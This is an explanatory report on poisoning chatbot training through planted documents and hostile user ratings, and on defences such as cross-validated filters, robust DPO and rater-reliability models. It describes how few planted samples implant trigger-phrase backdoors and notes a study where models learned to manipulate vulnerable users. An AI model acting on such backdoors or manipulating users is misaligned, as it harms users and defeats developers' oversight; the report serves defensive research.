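A much larger study of a different kind of training also found that the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the text that models learn from at the start. They wanted to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The behaviour in this study was producing gibberish.

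Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Planting 250 documents worked at every size, but planting 100 was not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They planted examples that taught Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when they fine-tuned it through the company's public service, though there they supplied the whole training set.

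These counts don't apply directly to ratings. The models learned by imitating text that the attacker had written, whereas a user can only reward what the chatbot already produces. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

Planted examples that contain a trigger phrase are also hard to dilute with other data, because nobody else's data contains the phrase and so nothing contradicts them. An obscure topic could have the same effect in user feedback, but a popular one could not.

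The closest test of planted votes is *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), which simulated an annotator who adds a trigger to harmful prompts and votes for the more harmful of two replies. A chatbot user who is asked to choose between two replies can do nearly the same. With 212 planted votes, 0.5% of the total, the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 75% to 44%, meaning it preferred the harmful reply more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts held up.

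Reliably changing the chatbot itself took about ten times as many bad votes as misleading the reward model. The backdoor reliably survived the next stage of training only when about 5% of the votes, or roughly 2,100, were bad. Fewer were enough if the attack covered a single topic or training went on for longer. Rando and Tramèr say the chatbot was harder to change partly because the attacker doesn't control the replies it writes in that stage. They also assumed that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts there, so a developer who used other prompts would presumably be harder to attack.

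DPO has no separate reward model to protect it in this way, yet results under it vary widely. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried to make 22 models mention a brand or a political subject after a trigger. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to make two models speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. In both studies the attacker supplied the text of the planted replies, an advantage ordinary users lack.

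| Experiment | Training | Planted share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues, invented animal | KTO | 10% | False choice 51–65% (5% before) |
| Hillel and colleagues, invented animal | DPO | 10% | False choice about 11% |
| Wu and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 10% | Planted attitude in 30% of answers (1% before) |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 10% | Planted attitude in 7% of answers (1% before) |
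| Fu and colleagues, most resistant model | DPO | 3% | Mentions up by 0.7 points on average |
| Fu and colleagues, most vulnerable model | DPO | 3% | Mentions up by 82 points on average |

Larger models were harder to change in some model families and easier to change in others. The effect also depended on the target. The same share of planted feedback raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B mentioned Donald Trump by 47 points, but raised its rate for immigration by less than 1 point. A developer therefore can't infer much about its own model from any single row of the table.

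Wu and colleagues found a likely reason for their weak results. After training, the Qwen model gave the planted reply a higher probability than the alternative in 99.6% of the planted pairs, up from 1.3%, yet it seldom expressed the attitude in new answers. DPO rewards a model for widening the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected replies, which it can do by making the rejected reply less likely while the preferred one remains rare.

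The choice of planted votes may matter too. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that attacks on DPO training needed only a fraction of the usual planted data if the attackers could inspect the model's internals and select the most influential pairs. Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot don't have that access. When Rando and Tramèr attacked a reward model, picking the most harmful conversations worked little better than picking at random.

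The strongest evidence that shares matter comes from Fu and colleagues, who varied the planted share from 0.01% to 5%. For Llama-3-8B and the target "Tesla", they fitted this formula:

ln f = 143r − 7.4

Here f is the fraction of replies that mention Tesla and r is the planted share. Each percentage point added to r multiplies f by about four. At a share of 3%, the formula predicts mentions in about 4.5% of replies. At 0.02%, the share in the salt cod example, it predicts 3% more mentions than with no planting, which nobody would notice.

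Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of planted data can change a model substantially, though their formula suggests otherwise for very small shares. They used one dataset throughout, so the number of planted examples rose with the share, and the fit doesn't show which of the two caused the effect. Souly and colleagues and Hillel and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they varied the clean data separately.

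### When more honest feedback helps

A large user base should protect popular questions much better than obscure ones, because honest users are there to contradict the planted ratings. On obscure questions, extra honest data may not help and can even strengthen the planted behaviour.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

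The ordinary lists provided a contrast. Without them, training could link German to number lists in general, which has no effect in a normal chat. With them, the name was the only thing left to link it to. General instruction data in place of the ordinary lists produced no German at all. Clarke and colleagues summarise the effect in a simple model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the strength of the planted behaviour, from 0 to 1, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of planted and clean examples. The value q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones, and a and c are constants. With the researchers' illustrative constants (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 planted examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 when combined with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. With unlimited clean data, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of planted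 examples. For 200 planted examples, that limit is about 0.12.

Clarke and colleagues trained small models by imitation rather than on ratings, so their result is more a warning about dilution than a forecast. Their clean examples also never included the trigger, whereas honest votes on salt cod would directly contradict the planted ones.

They also found a limit. Models learn from examples in batches, and once a batch contained fewer than one planted example on average, more clean data weakened the behaviour again. At a planted share of 0.02%, that would be true of any batch with fewer than 5,000 examples. Extreme dilution may therefore offer some protection even when nobody contradicts the planted ratings, though Souly and colleagues' backdoors worked at far smaller shares.

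An honest majority can also fail to cancel out a minority's feedback because a chatbot can learn to treat the two groups differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers trained models on feedback from simulated users, of whom as few as 2% were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest. The vulnerable users were not trolls, but feedback from trolls might similarly teach a chatbot to be offensive mainly to people who write like them.

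Sampling is a more dependable source of dilution. The counts in these experiments include only planted examples that reached training, and a company may train on only a small part of its feedback. If it uses one vote in a hundred, about 2 of the 200 planted votes on salt cod would reach training. They would still be about 80% of the votes used on that question, but two votes are probably too few to teach a model much. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) applies the same reasoning to web pages, measuring whether planted propaganda survives the collection and filtering of training text.

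Sampling protects less when a company oversamples a rare signal, as Meta did with hearts. The effect of the ratings that are sampled depends on how the company uses them. Nie and colleagues found that models trained on thumbs-up ratings favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions, because users tended to wait for the final answer before rating. Partly for this reason, they used such ratings only to help rank candidate replies. In a system like that, planted ratings could change which of several already written replies the chatbot gave, but the ranking would also depend on scores based on trained annotators' preferences.

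## Filtering ratings that disagree with a model's prediction

A developer can't check millions of ratings by hand. But if most ratings are honest, a model trained on them will learn roughly what honest users think, and the developer can suspect the ratings it fails to predict. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) built and compared several filters based on this idea. The researchers worked at Meta, which later used one of the filters on BlenderBot 3's ratings.

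### Checking each rating with a model that hasn't seen it

A model can memorise a false label during training and then agree with it. The model that checks a rating therefore mustn't have trained on it, and cross-validation is a way to arrange this:

1. Split the ratings into equal parts, called folds. The code that Ju and colleagues released uses three.
2. Set one fold aside, train a model on the others, and have it predict every rating in the fold it hasn't seen.
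3. Repeat this for each fold, so that every rating has a prediction.
4. Compare the predictions with what users actually said, and remove or reverse the suspicious ratings.
5. Train the final model on the result.

Developers also use a small validation set to decide when to stop training and how strict the filter should be. It comes from the same users as the training data, so Ju and colleagues cleaned it too.

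The method works only if true labels outnumber false ones. When Ju and colleagues simulated users who all gave the wrong label half the time, the trained model was also wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

### Judging the rating or the user

A per-example filter removes every rating that differs from the held-out model's prediction. One variant reverses these ratings instead, which keeps more data but turns an honest rating into a false one whenever the model is wrong. Another method, soft bootstrapping, keeps every rating and trains the model towards a blend of the user's label and the model's own current prediction.

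A per-user filter counts how often each user's ratings disagree with the model's predictions, and drops all ratings from users who exceed a threshold. This also discards any correct ratings a troll gave. Ju and colleagues therefore tried a combined filter, which drops all ratings from the worst users and then removes individual doubtful ratings from everyone else.

They also tried a soft score, which considers the rating and the user together:

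score(x) = α·f(x) + (1 − α)·g(the user's other ratings)

Here f(x) is the probability that the held-out model gave to the rating the user chose. If the model put the chance of a thumbs-up at 70%, then f is 0.7 for a thumbs-up and 0.3 for a thumbs-down. The value g is the average f of the user's other ratings, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the rating's own f counts toward the score. The filter drops any rating that scores below a cut-off.

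Suppose α and the cut-off are both 0.5, and a doubtful rating has an f of 0.4. If the user's other ratings average 0.9, the score is 0.65 and the filter keeps the rating. If they average 0.3, the score is 0.35 and the filter drops it. With that lower average, the filter would also drop a fairly plausible rating with an f of 0.6, because it would score 0.45.

The soft score becomes a per-example filter when α is 1, and when α is 0, each rating's score depends entirely on the user's other ratings. Ju and colleagues contradict their own formula at one point by writing that α = 0 gives the per-example filter.

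The value of g depends on having enough ratings from the same person. Simulated users in the main experiment supplied about ten each, but real users often supply far fewer. At the rate users give hearts on Meta AI, an average user would have to receive about 10,000 replies to give ten. A troll who rates once from each of many accounts has no earlier ratings on any of them.

### The SafetyMix experiments

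Ju and colleagues compared the filters on a benchmark they called SafetyMix, where the task was to learn to separate safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from users. The messages came from an earlier collection of 30,000 written by crowdworkers. Half were ordinary and half were meant to fool a classifier, for instance by being offensive without using offensive words. The researchers simulated the users by taking labels they knew to be correct and changing some of them to imitate different kinds of troll.

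The experiments used seven types of user, including helpers, who always labelled correctly. In each experiment with trolls, half the users were helpers and the other half were trolls of one type. The training set had only 200 messages, so there were about 20 users. The table shows the final model's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, with safe and unsafe messages given equal weight. Each figure is an average of five or ten runs.

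| Other half of the users | No filter | Per-example removal | Per-user removal | Combined | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpers | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Trolls: flip 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls: the same, on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls: label 80% at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
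| Safe trolls: mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls: mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls: send only subtle unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined filter reduced the error from 31% to 12% when trolls flipped labels. Removing exactly the trolls' data reduced it to 8%, which is higher than the 4% when all users were helpers because less data was left to learn from.

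Ju and colleagues conclude that user-level methods work best. This is true of the combined filter, which had the best or joint-best result in every row with trolls except the last. But per-user removal alone did worse than per-example removal against four types of troll and no better against the other two. Knowing the user's history helped mainly when the filter could still evaluate ratings individually.

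The filters also removed many true labels. Precision is the share of removed labels that were false, and recall is the share of false labels that the filter removed. Against label-flipping trolls, the combined filter had a precision of 54% and a recall of 83%. About 80 of the 200 labels were false, so it must have removed about 66 false labels and about 57 true ones. That left roughly 77 labels, 14 of them false. The filter reduced the false share from 40% to 18% but removed more than half the training set.

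The soft score removed more labels in this experiment. It caught 95% of the false labels, but only 52% of the labels it removed were false. That left about 54 labels, four of them false. The final model's error was still higher than with the combined filter, 15% against 12%, probably because it had so few labels to learn from. A developer with millions of ratings could lose the same share with less harm, provided the honest ratings removed aren't all of one kind.

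When every user was a helper, the soft score and soft bootstrapping did not measurably raise the error. The combined filter and per-example removal raised it from 4% to 5%, and per-user removal raised it to 6%. The harm is probably greater in practice, because SafetyMix helpers always gave the officially correct answer, so there were no honest outliers for a filter to remove by mistake. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because few products are likely to have a user base that is half trolls. With fewer trolls there is less error to remove, but the harm to honest users remains.

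### Trolls who teach the filter

No filter that removed or reversed labels helped against gaslight trolls. Soft bootstrapping had the same 21% error as using no filter, and all the others did worse.

The likely reason is that the trolls' labels also train the held-out models. Every subtle unsafe message in the training data was labelled "safe", so a model trained on two of the folds learned that such messages were safe, and its predictions matched the trolls' labels in the third. The model also became too likely to classify other messages as safe, so its predictions presumably conflicted with the labels of helpers who had correctly marked ordinary messages as unsafe.

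The precision and recall figures fit this account for two of the filters. Per-example removal caught about 12 of the 100 false labels but also removed about 29 true ones, which raised the false share from 50% to 55%. The soft score caught about 7 false labels and removed about 25 true ones. Considering the user's other ratings could not help, because a gaslight troll's ratings all agreed with the model, which gave the troll a high average.

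Per-user removal had the worst result in the table. It dropped 63% of the gaslight trolls' labels and no honest ones, which should have helped, yet its error rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues don't explain why. The cause may be the validation set, which had only 24 labels, since a filter that drops whole users could leave very few of them.

A developer can avoid this problem by using a judge that hasn't learned from the suspect ratings. When Peng and colleagues rechecked complaints about refusals, their judge was an existing large language model, so the complaining users had no chance to train it. But the filter then has the judge's blind spots. If it dropped complaints the judge disagreed with, it would probably lose some of the most useful feedback, like the complaints Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that pointed out faults a model had missed.

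### The filters on BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues also tried the soft score on real conversations from BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the filters had to find the messages the crowdworkers considered bad. The researchers set f to an existing classifier's score for how safe a message was, and g to the average score of the user's other messages. The soft score found bad messages more accurately than the per-example filter for various values of α.

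This supports the idea that users who misbehave tend to do so repeatedly, but it concerns what people typed, not how they rated replies. The safety classifier was also a rough tool, since only 42% of the users' poor messages were rude or inappropriate. The rest had other faults, such as being off topic.

Xu and colleagues ran the more relevant test, because they filtered real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They applied per-user removal to 94,428 ratings, dropping users who disagreed too often with the held-out predictions. They trained reward models to tell good replies from bad ones and tested them on replies about which three crowdworkers had all agreed. They also tested whether each model could tell safe messages from unsafe ones.

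| Training data | Good or bad | Safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings, unfiltered | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings, filtered | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Paid annotations | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Paid annotations and filtered ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |

Filtering raised accuracy by 1.3 points, a small and uncertain gain. The researchers set aside 8% of about 23,000 paid annotations for testing. If that was the test set, it had at most about 1,800 replies, and each accuracy figure has a margin of error of nearly 2 points. The crowdworkers' checks suggested that even hostile users mostly rated honestly. If so, a small gain is expected, because a filter can't improve ratings much when few of them are dishonest.

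Paid annotation made a much bigger difference. Part of its advantage comes from the test, which used crowdworkers' opinions as the right answers and so favoured models trained on such opinions, but the gap is large. In a separate comparison, training on 1,931 paid annotations gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for around 80,000 user ratings. Adding the user ratings to 19,312 paid annotations raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. In the table, adding filtered ratings to the paid annotations reduced accuracy on safety by nearly 3 points.

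The reward model may have done some filtering itself, since it learns what many ratings have in common and can smooth over individual errors. Xu and colleagues trained a small version of the chatbot in two ways, directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and indirectly on labels from a reward model trained on those ratings. Their main reward model rated 85.1% of the replies good with the direct method and 89.5% with the indirect one. The indirect method also supplied labels for replies that no user had rated, so the improvement can't all be attributed to smoothing.

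They used a different per-user rule for the full-size chatbot, discarding positive examples from anyone who had sent unsafe messages. The finished chatbot was clearly better than the old one, but they didn't test how much the rule contributed.

### Training losses that allow for errors

A developer can also keep every rating and change the training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, to allow for errors. The best-known example is robust DPO, from Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. It assumes that each vote has the same chance ε of pointing the wrong way, and that ε is known and below one half:

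robust loss = [(1 − ε) × L(vote as recorded) − ε × L(vote reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

L is the ordinary loss. The subtraction cancels the effect of the false votes on average. Suppose ε is 0.1, and let a be the ordinary loss on the true vote and b the loss on its reverse. The recorded vote is right nine times in ten, and the robust loss is then (0.9a − 0.1b)/0.8. When the recorded vote is wrong, the robust loss is (0.9b − 0.1a)/0.8. The weighted average of the two is exactly a, the loss the developer would have had with no errors.

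Robust DPO does this without identifying any false votes. It adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the force of every vote, including the false ones. The same correction works for reward models. Suppose a reward model scores reply A 2 points above B, and everyone prefers A, but 30% of the votes have been flipped at random (ε = 0.3). Under the ordinary loss, a vote for A pushes with a force of 0.12 and a vote for B with 0.88. The total force of 100 votes is then 70 × 0.12 − 30 × 0.88, or −18, and A's lead shrinks. With the correction, the forces are 0.87 and 1.63, and the total is about +12, the same as 100 honest votes would produce under the ordinary loss.

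The correction needs more data, because the errors cancel only over many votes. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that if ε is the error rate, matching the results from clean data takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many votes. That is about 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

They tested robust DPO by training a small language model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, 40% of them flipped. The reviews scored 0.99 out of 1 for positive sentiment, the same as with clean data. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, and conservative DPO, an older method that treats every vote as slightly uncertain, scored 0.83.

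In that experiment the researchers knew the error rate because they had created the errors. For a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, they had to try several rates, and got the best results with 10%, the lowest they tried. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the error rate in the same dataset at 39%. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since preferences are subjective and an "error" may just be a minority opinion. But a developer who believed the 39% figure would expect to need about 20 times as much data, compared with 1.6 times at 10%.

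### Why trolls break the assumption

Robust DPO depends on errors being independent, meaning that a false vote is equally likely on any question and from any user. This may be roughly true of accidental misclicks, but it isn't true of trolls' votes, because the same people cast many of them and a campaign concentrates them on its target.

In the salt cod example, the planted votes were only 0.02% of the total but made the split on that question 205 to 45 in favour of the wrong answer. Setting ε to 0.02% would change almost nothing. Setting it to 10% would increase the wrong answer's lead from 1.5 to 2.2, because the method would treat some of the 45 votes for the correct answer as random errors. With ε at 20%, the lead would have no upper limit. No choice of ε below one half can put the correct answer ahead, because the method always treats the majority answer on each question as correct.

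Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested what happens when errors aren't independent. They flipped the votes on 30% of 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit, either at random or in a pattern designed to pull the model in the opposite direction from honest training. They then measured how far each resulting model was from one trained on the clean votes, where 0 means no difference.

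| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 1.066 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.335 |
| Penalty for moving from the starting model | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.118 |

Robust DPO was the best of these methods against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, even though the researchers gave it the correct error rate both times.

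Dr. DPO, introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), failed in much the same way as the filters did against gaslight trolls. It gives less weight to votes that are hard for the model to fit. Once the model has started to learn from the planted votes, honest votes that contradict them become hard to fit, so Dr. DPO gives the honest votes less weight.

Trimming, the researchers' own defence, removes the pairs whose reversal could change the model most, whoever voted on them. It doesn't try to identify false votes. It worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly those pairs, reducing the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against the targeted attack in the table, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. The penalty provided most of the protection, and trimming added a little.

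Such defences can do more harm than the attack they are meant to prevent. In a smaller experiment on three datasets with 5% of the votes flipped, the methods with the penalty produced models at least twice as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did. Trimming 30% of the pairs when there was no attack moved the model by 0.018, nearly half as much as flipping 30% of the votes at random.

The targeted attack was a worst case because the attacker could see the whole dataset and choose which votes to reverse, which no group of ordinary users can do. The experiment also used a simple model that scored fixed summaries of the text, not a full language model. It shows how badly these losses can fail when errors aren't independent, but it doesn't predict what a real campaign would do to a chatbot.

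### What newer filters add

Recent methods mostly judge each vote or annotator separately instead of using a single error rate. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) learns a weight for every pair during training. When the researchers flipped 10% of the votes at random, replies from ordinary DPO beat those from ordinary DPO trained on the original votes 45.9% of the time, and 34.5% of the time when they flipped 30%. Robust DPO averaged 45.3% across the flip rates. The weighted method stayed between 53% and 55%, slightly better than ordinary DPO trained on the original votes, perhaps because those votes already contained errors. This test is much more realistic than SafetyMix because it used a real language model. But the flips were random, and the weighting might not work against users who make their false votes agree with one another.

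*SAFER* (2025) instead examines the reward model's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into features people can interpret, to find the preference pairs that most affect how the reward model handles safety. That could help a developer notice that a batch of votes is having a specific effect on the reward model, though it doesn't show why people voted as they did.

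*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) is the closest successor to per-user filtering. It estimates the right answers and each annotator's reliability together, then uses the reliability scores to weight each pair in training, so it doesn't have to discard anyone completely, as per-user filtering does. One of its two datasets didn't identify the annotators, so the researchers used each annotation's position in the list as a substitute, which they acknowledge may have made the estimates less precise. The annotators were inconsistent rather than hostile, and the study doesn't test how a determined troll could affect the scores.

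Removing people can also change the result far more than correcting a few errors would. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets. This reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many inconsistent answers don't express real preferences. If they are right, the filtered verdicts are better, but removing sincere annotators who gave the same answers would have changed the verdicts just as much.

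## Scoring users against one another and against checked answers

Ju and colleagues' filters compared each rating with a model's prediction, and gaslight trolls got past them by teaching the model their own view. A developer can instead have several users rate the same reply and compare their ratings directly. This requires only a table of who gave which rating to which reply, not a language model. The developer uses the table to estimate a corrected label for each reply and a trust score for each user, which indicates how much to believe that user's feedback.

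### Estimating replies and raters together

The developer doesn't know which replies are good or how often each user is mistaken, but it could work out either one from the other. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates both at once. Statisticians call this a latent class model because nobody observes the true class of each item, which here is whether a reply is good.

For thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the model has one number for the replies and two for each user:

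- π is the share of replies that are good.
- a is the chance that the user gives a good reply a thumbs-up.
- b is the chance that the user gives a bad reply a thumbs-up.

A helper has a high *a* and a low *b*. Someone who likes everything has a high value for both, and someone who clicks at random has 0.5 for both. A troll who reverses every rating has a low *a* and a high *b*. The model assumes that users make mistakes independently of one another, and that each user's habits are the same for every reply.

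The estimation alternates between replies and users:

1. Guess the chance g that each reply is good, for instance from its share of thumbs-up ratings.
2. Estimate π and every user's a and b from these guesses, counting a reply with g = 0.7 as 70% good and 30% bad.
3. Recalculate g for each reply from the new estimates:

g = πG / (πG + (1 − π)B)

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

G is the probability of the reply's recorded ratings if the reply is good, and B is their probability if it is bad. Each round makes the recorded ratings at least as probable as before, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best.

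### Three raters and five replies

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo rate the same five replies. The last four columns give the estimated chance that each reply is good.

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | Up | Down | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 2 | Up | Up | Down | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 3 | Down | Down | Up | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0 |
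| 4 | Up | Down | Down | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 5 | Down | Down | Up | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0 |

Reply 4 would count as bad under a majority vote, because Ben and Cleo both gave it a thumbs-down. In the model's final estimates it is good, because Cleo contradicted both of the others on the remaining four replies, which makes her thumbs-down evidence in the reply's favour. Those estimates also show Ana as always right, Cleo as always wrong, and Ben as having missed one of the three good replies. If the developer reverses Cleo's ratings, they are as useful as Ana's.

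Five replies are too few for real use. Ilagan (2023) points out in *Learning to love diligent trolls* that fitting the model takes at least twice as many replies as users, and that each user must have given both kinds of rating.

### The same fit with good and bad swapped

Now suppose replies 1, 2 and 4 are bad and the other two are good. Then Cleo is always right, Ana is always wrong, and Ben is wrong four times out of five.

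This swapped version fits the table exactly as well as the original. In the original, a reply is good with probability 0.6, and a good reply gets a thumbs-up from Ana, a thumbs-up from Ben and a thumbs-down from Cleo with probability 1 × 2/3 × 1, so the pattern in the first two rows has probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. In the swapped version, a reply is bad with probability 0.6, and the three users rate bad replies as they rated good ones before, so the pattern again has probability 0.4. Under both versions, the table's three patterns have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, which match how often they occur.

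More ratings would not show the developer who is right, because swapping the classes leaves the probability of any set of ratings unchanged. Ratings show only who agrees with whom, so the developer needs other information as well. The procedure favoured Ana only because it started from the share of thumbs-up ratings, and so from the majority's opinion. It would have favoured Ana and Ben just the same if they had been trolls.

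We can choose between the two versions by assuming an honest majority, though a bare majority may not be enough. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, in *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing*, propose a simpler score based on disagreement. On each contested item, a worker's penalty is one divided by the number of workers who gave the same label. In the table above, the average penalties are 0.5 for Ben, 0.6 for Ana and 0.9 for Cleo. Ben has the lowest because he always sided with the majority.

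Jagabathula and colleagues analysed this score for adversaries who give every item the same label, assuming many workers per item and equal numbers of good and bad items. If honest workers are right 75% of the time on average, even a perfect worker scores better than the adversaries only when more than two-thirds of all workers are honest. They also proved that when adversaries collude and can see the honest labels, any method that uses only the labels must get some minimum number of items wrong.

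### Decoding a majority of trolls

Ilagan assumed that the larger class of replies is the safe one, instead of making an assumption about the users. In the simulations, 50 users labelled 200 replies as safe or unsafe. Five randomly chosen users labelled each reply, so each user labelled about 20. Helpers got 5% of their labels wrong. Trolls made up either 50% or 90% of users. "Diligent" trolls reversed the correct label, and "lazy" trolls chose one at random, either 80% or 95% of the time.

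The latent class model always beat a majority vote. When 90% of users were diligent trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the model was highly accurate, while the vote would get only about 2% of messages right. Trolls this consistent give the developer nearly the same information as helpers do, and Ilagan argues against removing them from the data.

When lazy trolls made up the same share of users, the model was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. The most random of these trolls were right 52.5% of the time, so reversing their labels would gain almost nothing. About 58% of the messages would also have had no helper among their five raters. No method can recover much from such ratings. Since only 30% of the messages were unsafe, a developer could get 70% of the labels right by calling every message safe.

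Ilagan lacked the computing power to run Ju and colleagues' filters on the same data. The filters would probably have failed against a diligent majority, because cross-validation also relies on true labels outnumbering false ones.

Diligent trolls are easy to decode partly because they lie about everything. Members of a campaign against one kind of recipe could rate all other replies honestly. If each member lied in one rating out of 20, the model would estimate that they were about 95% reliable and apply that estimate to their recipe ratings too. Their false ratings would also all be on the same replies, which breaks the assumption that users make mistakes independently. If the model mistook an honest user with unusual preferences for a diligent troll and reversed their ratings, the developer would train the chatbot towards the opposite of what that user wanted.

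### Whether most replies are safe

Ilagan's assumption is reasonable for a decent chatbot's replies as a whole, since crowdworkers called most replies good even in BlenderBot 3's hostile conversations. But a developer may well collect extra ratings for replies that somebody has already complained about. Most of the replies that BlenderBot 3's users marked as off topic were bad, so in a batch of those the method would swap the good and bad classes and get nearly every label wrong.

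Small batches carry the same risk, as Ilagan acknowledges. If 30% of messages are unsafe, about one in 20 batches of ten messages will contain more unsafe messages than safe ones. The assumption does not help with pairwise votes, because the better reply should appear on the left about as often as on the right.

The lack of overlap between raters is a bigger obstacle, because a user who clicks thumbs-down in a private chat is usually the only person who has seen the reply. To get five ratings per message, a company would have to show parts of people's conversations to strangers and ask users for five times as many ratings. It could protect privacy by using invented conversations, but trolls might recognise the shared questions and answer those honestly.

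### Linking users who rate different replies

Users can overlap in what they compare even if they never see the same text. Two visitors to Chatbot Arena seldom vote on the same conversation, but they often compare the same two models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, used this to give each voter an ability θ in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(voter prefers model A to model B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(R(A) − R(B))))

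R is a model's score. A voter with a positive θ tends to agree with the overall ranking, one with a θ near zero votes almost at random, and one with a negative θ tends to vote in reverse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics, describes giving each rater a number like θ as a common way to model differences between annotators.

Reversing the sign of every θ and every R leaves the formula unchanged, so the swap problem returns. When *am-ELO* fitted real votes from five random starting points, two runs produced one ranking and the other three produced its exact reverse. The paper solves this by requiring the voters' abilities to add up to 1, which in effect assumes that most voters are responsible. In tests that corrupted the votes of up to half the voters, the method identified the affected voters with a score of about 90 out of 100, counting both misses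 and false alarms.

The method scored only voters who had cast at least 50 votes. The dataset held 33,000 votes from 13,000 internet addresses, but only 42 voters met that threshold. They supplied 4,321 votes, about 13% of the total.

A shared reward model can link users who rated none of the same items, because what it learns from one user's votes changes its predictions about another's. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated data and robot-control tasks, with every rater judging different pairs. The reward model starts with no preferences, so its first update is roughly an equal vote among the raters. In simulations with every possible mix of ten reliable, random and adversarial raters, it learned the right preferences about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. When adversaries were in the majority,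 it learned the reverse. It reversed the votes of a rater who lied consistently, but ended up ignoring one who lied only part of the time.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply a similar idea to language models, using the model's own prediction as a second opinion on each vote. If p is the probability the model gives to the recorded vote, and η is the user's estimated reliability, the chance that the vote is correct is:

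w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

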